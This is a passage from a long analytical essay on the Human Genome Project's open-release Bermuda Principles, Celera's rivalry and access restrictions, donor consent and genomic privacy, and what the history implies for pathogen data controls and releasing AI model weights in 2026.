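In March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. Celera had cut the public project's assembled pieces into fragments of 550 bases and fed them into its assembly program together with its own reads. It said it did this to break up any mistakes in the public assemblies. The three objected that the fragments were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length. Real reads fall at random, which leaves gaps and overlaps too short to detect. They argued that a program can simply rebuild the original piece from evenly spaced fragments.

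They tested this on chromosome 22, which the HGP had already finished. When they cut it into even fragments that covered each position twice, the program put half the sequence into continuous stretches of at least 421 kilobases. With random reads that covered each position five times, that length was only 11 kilobases. They pointed out that Celera had used the HGP's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes, and had published no assembly made from its own data alone.

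Celera's scientists, Myers, Sutton and colleagues, replied the following month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said they had cut up 677,708 separate pieces, most of them short and unordered, rather than the HGP's assembled genome, and had then ordered them using Celera's own paired reads. A paired read comes from the two ends of a DNA fragment of known length, so the distance between the ends is roughly known. They also repeated the chromosome 22 test under harder conditions. With perfect matching, half the sequence lay in stretches of at least 2,488 kilobases. When they allowed for errors in the data and included the repeats found across the rest of the genome, that length fell to about 20 kilobases.

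Myers and colleagues make a good case in their reply that the critics' simulation was too easy, since one clean chromosome is a poor model for a whole genome of rough data. They are less convincing on whether Celera's work was independent of the public data, because they conceded that neither of its two published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method.

Better evidence came two years later in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues. They described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own reads and 104,000 pairs of publicly available end reads, without the HGP's assembled sequence. By then a nearly complete public sequence was available for comparison. Celera's assembly reproduced 92.7 percent of it, and 97 percent of the matching sequence was in the right order and orientation.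 But half of Celera's assembly lay in continuous stretches of 23 kilobases or more, compared with 98 kilobases for one of the assemblies it had published using HGP data. Celera also made the new assembly ten months after the *Science* paper, using software it had improved while assembling the mouse genome.

Most of the authors had worked at Celera, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone could check their comparison against the public sequence. The comparison suggests that Celera could have produced a good draft almost by itself, though later and with more gaps, and that the HGP's data mainly saved the company time.

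Open release also hurt Celera, because every new public sequence reduced what the company could sell. Heidi Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that by the time Celera published its draft, only about 6 percent of human genes were in its data but not yet in the public databases. Venter said Celera's customers had signed up "knowing damn well" that the data would be public within two years, but "didn't want to wait for it".

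Waterston and colleagues treated Celera's use of their data as an argument for the Bermuda policy, because it had helped a second group publish a genome quickly. They concluded, "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer." That is reasonable if the aim is to sequence the genome as soon as possible, but less reassuring for a public project that also needs to show its funders that it is ahead.

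### The failed talks on pooling data

Open release weakened the HGP's bargaining position in the failed talks of December 1999. That autumn, some of its leaders had decided Celera's methods were working well enough for them to consider cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*. They arrived at the talks believing they had the outline of a deal, which included a short period of exclusive rights for Celera and a joint paper.

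Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, later called the period on offer "pretty meaningless". Celera wanted a much longer period, and it wanted its rights to cover improvements that public researchers made after the merger. According to the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), the public side's own announcement, Celera also wanted to license later products such as DNA chips, small devices that test thousands of genes at once.

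The HGP had little to trade for better terms, because Celera could already download the public data. Celera's negotiators suggested that if the talks failed, the company would use the combined data for its own paper. The HGP's representatives called this "a breach of scientific ethics", but the Bermuda Principles did not prevent it. White told the newspaper that the collapse of the talks was "not bad for us", and in February 2001 Celera did much what its negotiators had suggested.

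Celera's side said it had made its own offer to put its data in GenBank if users agreed to keep whatever they did with it freely accessible and not to compete with the company. Nature reported that, according to Celera, the HGP refused because its international agreements did not allow such limits. If so, the HGP's commitment to unconditional release kept it from getting early access to Celera's data, although the public databases would have found the ban on competing hard to accept in any case.

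### Whether rivalry sped up the work

The HGP originally planned to finish in 2005. In the autumn of 1998, a few months after Celera's launch, it moved the deadline to 2003, which it met. In February 1999 the heads of its largest centres met in Houston and agreed to produce a draft by the spring of 2000. Waterston had doubts. The centres had finished about 15 percent of the genome and could finish half by the end of 2000 with their existing methods. Sulston argued for the draft, and Collins later said this swayed the discussion. Producing the draft meant accepting somewhat lower quality.

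Five centres would do most of the sequencing: Sulston's in England, Waterston's in St. Louis, the Whitehead Institute, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute. The NIH gave the three American university centres (counting the Whitehead as part of MIT) $81.6 million over ten months, and the Department of Energy put $40 million into its own institute.

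Five smaller American centres received nothing in that round. André Rosenthal, who had risked his career to get daily release accepted in Germany, complained that the announcement made it seem as if his group was no longer needed. In May 1999 the German, French and Japanese groups kept their claims to parts of the genome, but only as long as they could keep up with the large centres. Following the release rule had made them members of the HGP but did not protect their share of the work.

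Much of this had begun before Celera launched, so not all of it can be attributed to the company.

| Change | Before May 1998 | After Celera's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Completion date | 2005 | 2003 |
| Draft sequence | Sulston and Waterston had failed to win support for one in 1994–95 | The large centres adopted one in February 1999 |
| Fewer, larger centres | NHGRI had called for applications from three to five; Sulston's centre was preparing a bid to raise its share of the genome from a sixth to a third | Five centres took most of the work |
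| New sequencing machines | The manufacturer had developed one, partly because public centres wanted it | Public centres bought them in large numbers |

Celera's clearest effect was on the HGP's decision to produce a draft genome. The idea had been around for years, but the HGP adopted it within nine months of Celera's launch. In May 1999, Collins told the international partners that Celera would soon announce a "complete" genome and that some in Congress wanted to shut down the public project.

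The machines are harder to separate from Celera. Older sequencers ran DNA through slabs of gel that staff had to prepare by hand, and Sulston's centre needed almost 450 slabs a day. The new ABI 3700 let the HGP work faster because it used fine tubes instead, loaded samples automatically and needed only about 15 minutes of attention a day. Its manufacturer was part of Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent. According to *The sequence of the human genome*, Celera grew out of discussions between the manufacturer and TIGR about what the machine could do.

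The public centres would surely have bought the machine anyway, but perhaps not so quickly. White told *Forbes* that launching Celera "set off an arms race" in which everyone had to buy new equipment. Perkin-Elmer profited from both sides, selling the machines for $300,000 each. The Whitehead Institute ordered 125 and Sulston's centre ordered 30. Sulston's staff had trouble at first getting the new equipment to work, their computers crashed repeatedly for nearly a month in the summer of 1999, and the centre fell behind its targets.

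Daily release probably explains little of why the HGP sped up, since the centres had been missing their targets under the same rule before Celera existed. The rule did put pressure on the centres in 1999, because anyone could see how much each had posted. But the five large centres also had to report their output to one another every Friday, which they could have done without making any data public.

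George Church of Harvard, whose team compared the two drafts in 2001, thought the rivalry had spurred a potentially sluggish public project. He called the drafts "surprisingly similar" in quality, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In human genome race, competition spurred better science*. His comparison shows that the HGP caught up with Celera's methods, but not how fast it would have gone without Celera. The company very likely made the public draft appear earlier. No one knows how much of the two years gained on the final sequence was due to Celera, and how much to better machines and money that funders already meant to spend.

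### Research on Celera's genes

Scientists began using the HGP's unfinished sequence well before the project ended. James Scott of the Hammersmith Hospital in London, for instance, used preliminary data from chromosome 22 to identify seven new genes relevant to heart disease. Such cases show that early release was useful, but they don't show how much research a restriction would have prevented.

Williams estimated this by comparing genes that had spent time under Celera's terms with genes that had not. Between 2001 and 2003, some genes were available only from Celera, on the terms it had agreed with *Science*. Each gene became free for everyone once the HGP sequenced it.

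Her data covered 27,882 genes. She counted 1,682 of them as Celera's because the company had been first to sequence every known messenger RNA made from each one. She measured what researchers had done with each gene by 2009, using a catalogue of links between genes and human traits and a directory of laboratories offering genetic tests.

In the table below, the last three columns give the shortfall for Celera genes as a share of the average for all genes.

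| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Raw shortfall | Adjusted for earlier papers | Also adjusted for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2001–2009 | 1.2 per gene | 2.1 per gene | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Any reported link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% | 22% |

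The raw shortfalls are probably too large, because Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. Some public laboratories had concentrated on genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and sequenced them early. This left Celera with a larger share of genes that few people had reason to study. Williams counted the papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000, before Celera published anything, and found fewer for Celera's genes, even when she compared them only with others sequenced in 2001.

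Williams therefore adjusted for those earlier papers, and then also for each gene's location, in case laboratories had favoured gene-rich chromosomes. Most of the shortfalls became smaller. She describes them as about 20 to 30 percent, though the individual estimates range from 12 to 35 percent. The effect on publications, which is the most often quoted, shrank the most.

### Two further checks

Counting old papers can't capture everything that makes a gene worth studying. So Williams also compared each gene with itself, before and after it left Celera's control. For gene *g* in year *y*, she estimated:

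outcome(*g*, *y*) = α + δ(*g*) + γ(*y*) + β × Celera(*g*, *y*) + ε(*g*, *y*)

Here α is a constant, and δ(*g*) stands for everything permanent about the gene, including its medical promise. γ(*y*) covers whatever affected all genes in a given year, such as a change in research funding. Celera(*g*, *y*) equals 1 while only Celera had sequenced the gene and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of Celera's control. ε is whatever remains unexplained.

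While a gene was under Celera's terms, it attracted 0.11 fewer publications a year, a drop equal to about 45 percent of the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a reported link to a trait, a reduction of 22 percent. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed at the higher level. Williams found no clear sign of a burst of papers followed by a fall, which would be expected if scientists had merely been waiting for the restrictions to end before publishing.

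For the other check, she looked only at Celera's genes. The HGP sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so the second group spent an extra year under Celera's terms. Earlier publications on a gene did not predict which group it fell into, which suggests that the HGP was not picking the most promising genes first.

Both groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers each year, but the genes released in 2003 remained behind in reported links to traits for the rest of the period. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had caused the permanent loss of a year of research. The differences between the groups were statistically significant in only some years, so this evidence is more tentative than the rest. Still, the results of the checks are mostly consistent, and it is hard to think of a hidden difference between genes that would explain all of them.

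It is not entirely clear what deterred researchers. A gene under Celera's terms was also missing from the public databases, where most biologists looked first. When the HGP sequenced the gene, the legal restrictions and the inconvenience of looking elsewhere ended at the same time, so Williams's comparison measures their combined effect.

Williams suggests several ways Celera's terms could have discouraged people. A company usually negotiated its licence after it had paid to develop a test, which weakened its bargaining position. To negotiate, it had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing tests too. Academics did not need a licence, but many hoped to commercialise their work later. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure she could share Celera's data with her own graduate students.

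A shortfall for Celera's genes also does not necessarily mean that scientists did less research overall. Those who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead, in which case the loss was the difference in value between the two lines of work. Williams calculated that Celera's genes would have had 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had matched the other genes sequenced in 2001. Those totals use the unadjusted differences between the two groups, so they are probably too high even before accounting for scientists who may have switched to other genes.

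Williams took Celera's entry as given and measured the later effects of its terms, not whether the world was better or worse off because the company existed. If Celera made the HGP work faster, research on every gene may have started earlier, and this could outweigh the harm to research on 1,682 of them. As one alternative, she mentions that a government could pay such a company a lump sum to put its data in the public domain.

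The study is good evidence for the Bermuda Principles' rules on unconditional use and deposit in a shared database. It provides much less evidence about daily release, because Williams compared restrictions lasting up to two years with no restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured what scientists gained from seeing data after a day instead of a month.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation on average, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2015, revised 2018). This is surprising given the results above, which might suggest that gene patents would be at least as harmful because they last much longer.

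Researchers matched the DNA sequences in US patent applications with scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for the same genes. Patented genes had attracted more research than other genes even before they were patented, the reverse of the problem with Celera's genes. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would therefore have made patents look harmless or even helpful.

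Sampat and Williams avoided this problem by comparing genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research before the applications. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. If the patent office assigns similar applications to examiners more or less at random, then which genes end up with patents depends partly on chance. Comparing applications gave small and fairly precise estimates of the effect. The estimates based on examiners were less precise but led to the same conclusion.

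The most likely explanation for the contrast with Celera is that a patent applicant has to disclose the sequence. Anyone could then read it, compare it with other genes and look for a link to disease, even if they would need a licence to sell a test. Celera's users had to accept a contract before they could see the data, and could not pass it on. The contract therefore got in the way at the start of a project, when most researchers do not yet know whether they have anything to sell.

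Companies also seem to have managed to license gene patents from one another. For-profit firms had filed 96 percent of the applications, and there was relatively little litigation. But the finding is an average, so a few patents could still have done serious harm. Sampat and Williams also did not study whether patents made genetic tests more expensive. They warn that the result may not apply elsewhere, because the US patent office had unusually strict rules on disclosing DNA sequences.

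This evidence counts against the patent argument for the Bermuda rule, because it suggests that Celera's access restrictions did more damage than the average gene patent. Sampat and Williams also point out that Celera relied on contracts after the patent office rejected its applications, so a policy that only prevents patents may encourage firms to restrict their data by contract instead.

### The end of Celera's database

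By 2003 the HGP had sequenced every gene in Celera's 2001 draft. Celera's scientists deposited their three human assemblies in GenBank with Istrail and colleagues' February 2004 paper. According to Agres's *Dueling Databases*, the company closed its subscription service in 2005 and released the rest of its data, 30 billion bases of human, rat and mouse sequence. Most of this must have been individual reads, since the assembled genomes of the three species would total only about nine billion bases.

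Celera had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the database, so a temporary lead over free data was worth a good deal to its customers. Collins said it would now be surprising if any company based its business on selling subscriptions to this kind of basic information. He was not neutral, since he had led the rival project, but Celera had made much the same decision. It became a healthcare company that developed and made gene-based products.

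## What open release did to safety

Critics of the Bermuda Principles in 1996 worried mainly about scientists releasing bad data. Concern grew later that someone might identify the people whose DNA the HGP had published, that insurers might use genetic information against their customers, and that terrorists might learn something useful from the genomes of dangerous microbes. The 1996 text covered neither donors nor dangerous uses, so people had to work out how to handle both afterwards.

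### Errors in the draft

The HGP's draft misled people. It appeared to contain 223 genes that had passed from bacteria into the human lineage, which would have been a striking discovery about evolution. Closer analysis suggested that many were bacterial contamination in the assembled sequence. The early estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 human genes was also far too high. By February 2014 the count had fallen to 20,805, according to *Extensive Error in the Number of Genes Inferred from Draft Genome Assemblies*.

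Daily release did not cause these mistakes. The HGP published them in its 2001 paper, after months of analysis and peer review, so waiting for publication would not have prevented them. Because the sequence was public, sceptics could search it for contamination themselves.

Preliminary, or draft, sequence was much less accurate than finished sequence. *Computational Biology Methods and Their Application to the Comparative Genomics* gives a typical draft error rate of one base in 1,000 to 2,000 and warns that mistakes carry over into every later analysis. *Genome assembly forensics* (Phillippy, Schatz and Pop, 2008) reports that a 2004 check of the HGP's finished sequence found one wrong base in 73,000. At these rates, a gene with 1,500 bases of protein-coding sequence would contain about one error in a draft, while about one such gene in 50 would contain an error in finished sequence. The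 same check found a more serious assembly mistake about every 2.6 million bases, or roughly 1,100 across the genome.

Because the HGP produced a draft first, scientists worked with less accurate sequence for much of the genome until 2003. Without the draft, they still would not have had a finished genome in 2000, because the centres would have been working through it region by region. A researcher looking for a disease gene was probably better served by a rough sequence of the relevant region than by a finished sequence that did not yet include it.

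Haste seems to have left few lasting gaps in the genome sequence. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) reports that the finished sequence covered an estimated 99 percent of the euchromatin, the part of the genome that holds nearly all the genes, and had 341 gaps. Chromosome 22 still had 11 gaps even though the HGP finished it in 1999, before the draft of the whole genome. Cole and colleagues later closed eight of them by combining several methods. Gaps like these probably had more to do with stretches of DNA that were hard to copy and read than with haste.

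The HGP's funders also kept paying until the sequence was finished. Phillippy and colleagues note that many other genomes remain drafts because checking them by hand costs too much.

### What the donors were told

The hurry did more damage to a promise the HGP had made to its donors. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on interviews and more than 100 archive documents, reports that project leaders learned in 1996 that laboratories had made some of their DNA libraries without informed consent. (A library is a set of copied fragments that together cover one person's genome.) One library apparently came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had donated it to science but had not specifically agreed to this use. Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who ran the two American programmes, decided to find new, anonymous donors.

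In the spring of 1997, ten men and ten women gave blood at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York. A counsellor numbered the samples without recording whose was whose, and Pieter de Jong, who led the work, picked one man's and one woman's at random. Nobody, including the volunteers, could then tell whose samples he had chosen. As further protection, the HGP planned to combine DNA from many people. The consent form said the researchers expected each volunteer to supply "no more than 10%" of the final sequence.

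One man, known only as RP11, supplied 74 percent of the 2001 draft genome. His DNA library was good, and it was the first of the new ones from Buffalo. By September 1998 project leaders were planning to take between 60 and 90 percent of the sequence from a single library. Collins was uneasy about the consent form's wording and asked colleagues in an email, "how far can we push this?" The following month he joined a call with the chair of Roswell Park's ethics board. The board then voted unanimously against trying to find the ten men and ask for their consent again. It reasoned that the form had stated an expectation, not a guarantee, that a search could expose the donor, and that delaying the genome would itself be unethical.

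Robert Waterston, Patrinos and de Jong told Undark that the race with Celera was the main reason. Waterston said there was no second library available and no time to wait for one. Collins said Celera was "not the driving factor at all". He and Eric Green, then director of NHGRI, cited the technical difficulty of combining DNA from many people. The timing supports Waterston's account, since the HGP had brought its deadline forward that September and de Jong had not yet completed his second new library.

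Many of the experts Undark consulted thought RP11 had probably suffered no concrete harm. Anyone with a sample of his DNA could match it to the reference whether he had supplied 7 percent of the reference or 70 percent. But the HGP had presented the 10 percent figure as part of his protection, and nobody asked him whether he accepted the change. Nobody has told him since, and Roswell Park no longer has the consent forms. A 2010 study used the public sequence to conclude that he had mixed African and European ancestry.

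The Bermuda rule made any such mistake permanent. Centres were supposed to post each assembly within about a day, so a donor who objected later could not have made his sequence private again.

Other projects dealt with donors more openly. The first ten volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which began enrolling people in the mid-2000s, knew that it would publish their genomes and made no great effort to hide their identities. They had to pass an exam on the consent form first. Misha Angrist, one of the ten, argues in Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research* that this let participants weigh the risks for themselves, though he does not recommend it for everyone. Celera's main donor was Craig Venter, who ran the company and so also knew what he was agreeing to.

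### Finding one person in pooled data

Studies of disease need medical histories as well as DNA, and a reference sequence comes without a medical history. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people who have a disease with the DNA of people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions. The NIH let only approved scientists see individual records from these studies. It let anyone download the pooled results, which showed how common each variant was in each group, because these results sped up the search for disease genes and did not seem to identify anyone.

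In August 2008, Homer and colleagues published a statistical method that could detect one person's DNA in a pool of many people's. In a study that pools 1,000 patients, each patient supplies two of the 2,000 copies of DNA at any position, and so can shift the frequency of a variant by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A single shift that small is too small to identify anyone. But someone who already has a person's genetic data can check whether the group's frequencies lean slightly towards that person's data across many positions, more than chance would explain. If they do, the person was probably in the group, and if the group consisted of patients, the person probably has the disease.

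The NIH removed the pooled files on 25 August (background sheet, NIH 2008). It called the step pre-emptive because outsiders were unlikely to have the detailed personal data the method required (*Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access*, NIH 2008). By then 140 people or institutions had downloaded the files, and the agency could not get them back (*DNA profiles blocked from public access*, Los Angeles Times). Other institutions, including the Broad Institute, followed the NIH (*DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*, Clabby 2009).

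About ten years later the NIH reopened most of the pooled results, but kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. It explained in *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that it knew of no case in which anyone had used the method on a real participant, except to show that it could work. Meanwhile, similar results had kept appearing in journals and other databases. The restriction therefore looks excessive in hindsight, though the NIH could not have known that in 2008.

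Individual records stayed under controlled access, with good reason. BioWorld's *DNA donor anonymity for the lucky few* describes researchers who identified several anonymous male donors by combining public details, such as age, with surnames from genealogy databases. They estimated that the approach would work for 10 to 20 percent of such men. Two NIH institutes responded by hiding some of the details. The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reports that the NIH kept the two tiers when it extended its sharing policy to more kinds of genomic data in 2014.

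Controlled access slows research. The committees that approve requests can take months, and scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Even Jones and Cook-Deegan (2021), two historians who admire the Bermuda Principles, accept the need for controlled access. In *Complicated legacies*, a collection of short essays in *Science*, they write that identifiable medical data cannot be treated like samples that people gave for a reference sequence.

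### The ethics programme

The HGP's founders expected trouble over genetic discrimination. In 1988 James Watson announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. The share of the NIH's project budget spent on this work reached 5 percent in 1991, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993. By the end of fiscal year 1999, the NIH and the Department of Energy had together spent more than $76 million on it, according to figures in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

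Some of the work influenced legislation. An ELSI task force on insurance sent recommendations to the Clinton administration's health reform team. That reform failed, but a 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which covers health insurers and employers but not life insurance. (The programme funds Dolan's own centre, which is a reason for some caution about the credit.)

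The programme paid for research, and its advisers could propose policies but not adopt them. In early 1996 Collins vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics, and Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest at his interference. Andrews later reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The other members resigned after an outside review, and the groups that replaced the working group mostly advised on grants. By 1998, when the HGP's leaders decided to rely on RP11, the independent-minded group that might have objected no longer existed.

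Legal protection also came late. The 2008 law passed twelve years after the Bermuda meeting and five years after the HGP ended. To discriminate, an employer or insurer needs information about a particular person, which the reference genome does not supply, so open release did not cause discrimination. But it may have brought useful genetic tests sooner, which would have lengthened the period when people could take them without full legal protection.

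A less direct harm concerned race. The draft genome supported the view that race is not a biological division, but Dorothy Roberts argues in *Complicated legacies* that it also revived the search for genetic differences between races. White supremacist websites have posted genetic studies, and in 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics publicly rejected claims of genetic "racial purity". ELSI researchers had recommended that scientists stop using race as a biological category, and Roberts was still asking them to do so in 2021.

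### The 2004 decision on pathogens

By 2004, immediate release and free access were also the usual policy for the genomes of microbes that cause disease. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, a US committee considered whether to change this policy. It concluded in the National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) that openness would increase security "by a substantial margin".

Much of the committee's argument concerned natural outbreaks. Scientists had shared data freely during the SARS epidemic of 2003, and restrictions would have slowed them. The committee also thought controls would fail, because genome files are small and easy to copy, many were already on computers around the world, and anyone refused access in the United States could look abroad. It also argued that a pathogen's sequence is not especially dangerous on its own, because using it to cause harm would take great skill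 and effort.

A milder option was to ask users to register with a name, address and institution. Many participants at the committee's workshop at first thought this a reasonable compromise. The committee rejected registration because a determined attacker could get round it and honest scientists feared that rivals would learn what they were working on. It left existing security classification in place and recommended that scientists and security experts meet regularly, in case later advances justified new limits.

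That recommendation matters because the argument about skill depended on the technology of 2004. Scientists have since used AI to produce new viruses, as Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

### A proposal to restrict new data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that could help people misuse AI. Biological AI models learn from data much as language models learn from text, and their abilities depend heavily on their training data. Some developers already leave certain data out of training, but if the data remain online, others can add them to a model later. The proposal would therefore control the data before developers get them, and leave almost all other biological data open.

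*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several members of the group, gives more detail. It describes five levels of data. The lowest level, which includes the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing system. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Unlike the Bermuda rule, these rules would cover private laboratories as well as government grantees. They would apply only to newly created data, which partly answers the 2004 committee's point that copies of the old data are everywhere.

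More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal that came before the framework, was more general, and included a call for data controls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) incorrectly reports that they endorsed the framework itself.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance a narrow set of data that gives a model a dangerous ability but not the related useful ones. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would be more likely to hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are preliminary and need testing. If models can learn dangerous abilities from ordinary data, the restrictions would have to be much broader to work.

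The companion paper also cites the HGP as a reason to expect that countries can agree on rules for data. The comparison is weaker than it looks. When Japan released its sequence late, everyone else still had the rest of the genome, but a restriction can fail if a single country posts the data openly.

Outbreaks are the hardest case for any restriction. Scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally favourable commentary on the proposal, suggests that the restrictions would have covered much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak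 would become, and an expert panel might not have met yet. An exception that started automatically with a new human disease would avoid that delay, but it would open the data when they might be most dangerous.

### Whether the record covers hazardous material

The human reference sequence could do little harm by itself. Insurers could not use it to learn about a particular customer, and attackers could not use it as a weapon. Because the Human Genome Project's open release of the sequence was not directly dangerous, it is weak evidence about what happens when hazardous material is released.

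The best reply is that scientists later applied the same openness to more hazardous material. Pathogen genomes have been freely available for decades, and no publicly known attack seems to have depended on one. Open data also helped scientists respond quickly to SARS and COVID-19. The 2008 episode also supports this reply, because the NIH's fears about pooled data did not come true even though 140 copies were already in circulation.

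This is good evidence that openness has large benefits and that experts can overestimate a danger, but poor evidence about rare disasters. If attacks happened at random at a steady rate, the 22 years without one since the 2004 report would be statistically compatible with an average of one every seven years. The harm from a single successful attack could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of faster research.

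The 2004 committee relied partly on the difficulty of using pathogen data, without claiming that the data were harmless in everyone's hands. That difficulty protected the public however freely the data circulated. A release that supplies some of the missing skill would weaken this protection, and people fear that releasing a capable model's weights might do so.

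## Whether a similar rule could work for model weights

In 2024 Lilian Coral argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the world should develop AI the way it had sequenced the human genome. She called for a meeting "similar to the Bermuda Accord", where governments and industry would set rules for deploying large language models and agree on how to keep them open. She also wanted the US government to help fund an open model that civic institutions could use.

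Coral proposed a Bermuda-type meeting but no such rule for weights, and she did not specify which parts of a model developers should release or how soon. Her history is also slightly oversimplified. She writes that governments agreed to release all sequence within 24 hours, but it was individual scientists who voted in 1996, and the text was less strict. She also describes Celera's project as complementary to the public one, omitting their rivalry. She does acknowledge that AI has no obvious finishing point and that many models are already in circulation.

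Applied to weights, the argument from the genome would go roughly like this:

1. Weights, like DNA sequence, are something that many people can use to make new things.
2. Early release stops any one company from controlling them.
3. The benefits of release exceed the harms, including harms that nobody can undo because nobody can recall the copies.
4. Developers can still cover the cost of training.
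5. Developers should therefore release weights on a schedule they agree in advance.

Someone could accept the first four steps for every existing model and still reject the fifth, because the schedule would also cover future models. The HGP's leaders did not have this problem, because they knew in 1996 that the centres would be producing more human DNA sequence in 2000, and that it would be about as harmless as the sequence they already had.

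### Who releases weights in late 2026

The most capable open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company launched it as a paid service on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI released them on time, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The leading American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

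Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. OpenAI and Google release weaker models openly, and in July 2026 both signed a letter supporting open models, led by Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic refused to sign, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026). OpenAI approved its 2025 open model partly because the model was behind the frontier, and launched the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days after releasing it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an opinion piece in favour of open models, describes keeping open models behind the frontier as an unspoken consensus among American developers.

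Models described as "open" have widely varying licences. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which is short and allows almost any use, including resale. Other Chinese developers have begun to restrict use by large businesses. Most of the licence terms below come from *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Model | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT licence |
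| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Free to modify and use commercially; companies that host models for others need a separate agreement if they earn over $20 million in any 12 months |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Revenue threshold of $20 million; its predecessor M2.7 banned commercial use |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Revenue threshold; a smaller version has a permissive licence |
| Ergo | Amazon | Amazon's own licence |

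The threshold for Kimi K3 is based on a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from Kimi. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting models owes Moonshot nothing, while a large cloud company may need an agreement from the first day. In Contreras's terms, Moonshot has ended knowledge latency for everyone but kept some rights latency for its largest potential competitors. Celera's terms were stricter because they required any company to pay for commercial use.

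### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as each open model on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177.

Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, having matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open model. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so these figures probably understate the closed developers' lead.

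Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the cyber abilities of the best open model of October 2026 with those of earlier closed models. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's weights, which may have shortened the cyber lag.

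Even when the lag is short, open models can still be far behind on some tasks. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi scored 77.9 on a software engineering test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2, but on a test of scientific computing tasks it scored 35.7 to Fable's 70.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Fable.

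### Whether weights are an input like sequence

Many people build on open weights. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, according to AI Frontiers. People can run these variants without sending private data to the original developer, and the developer can't later change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

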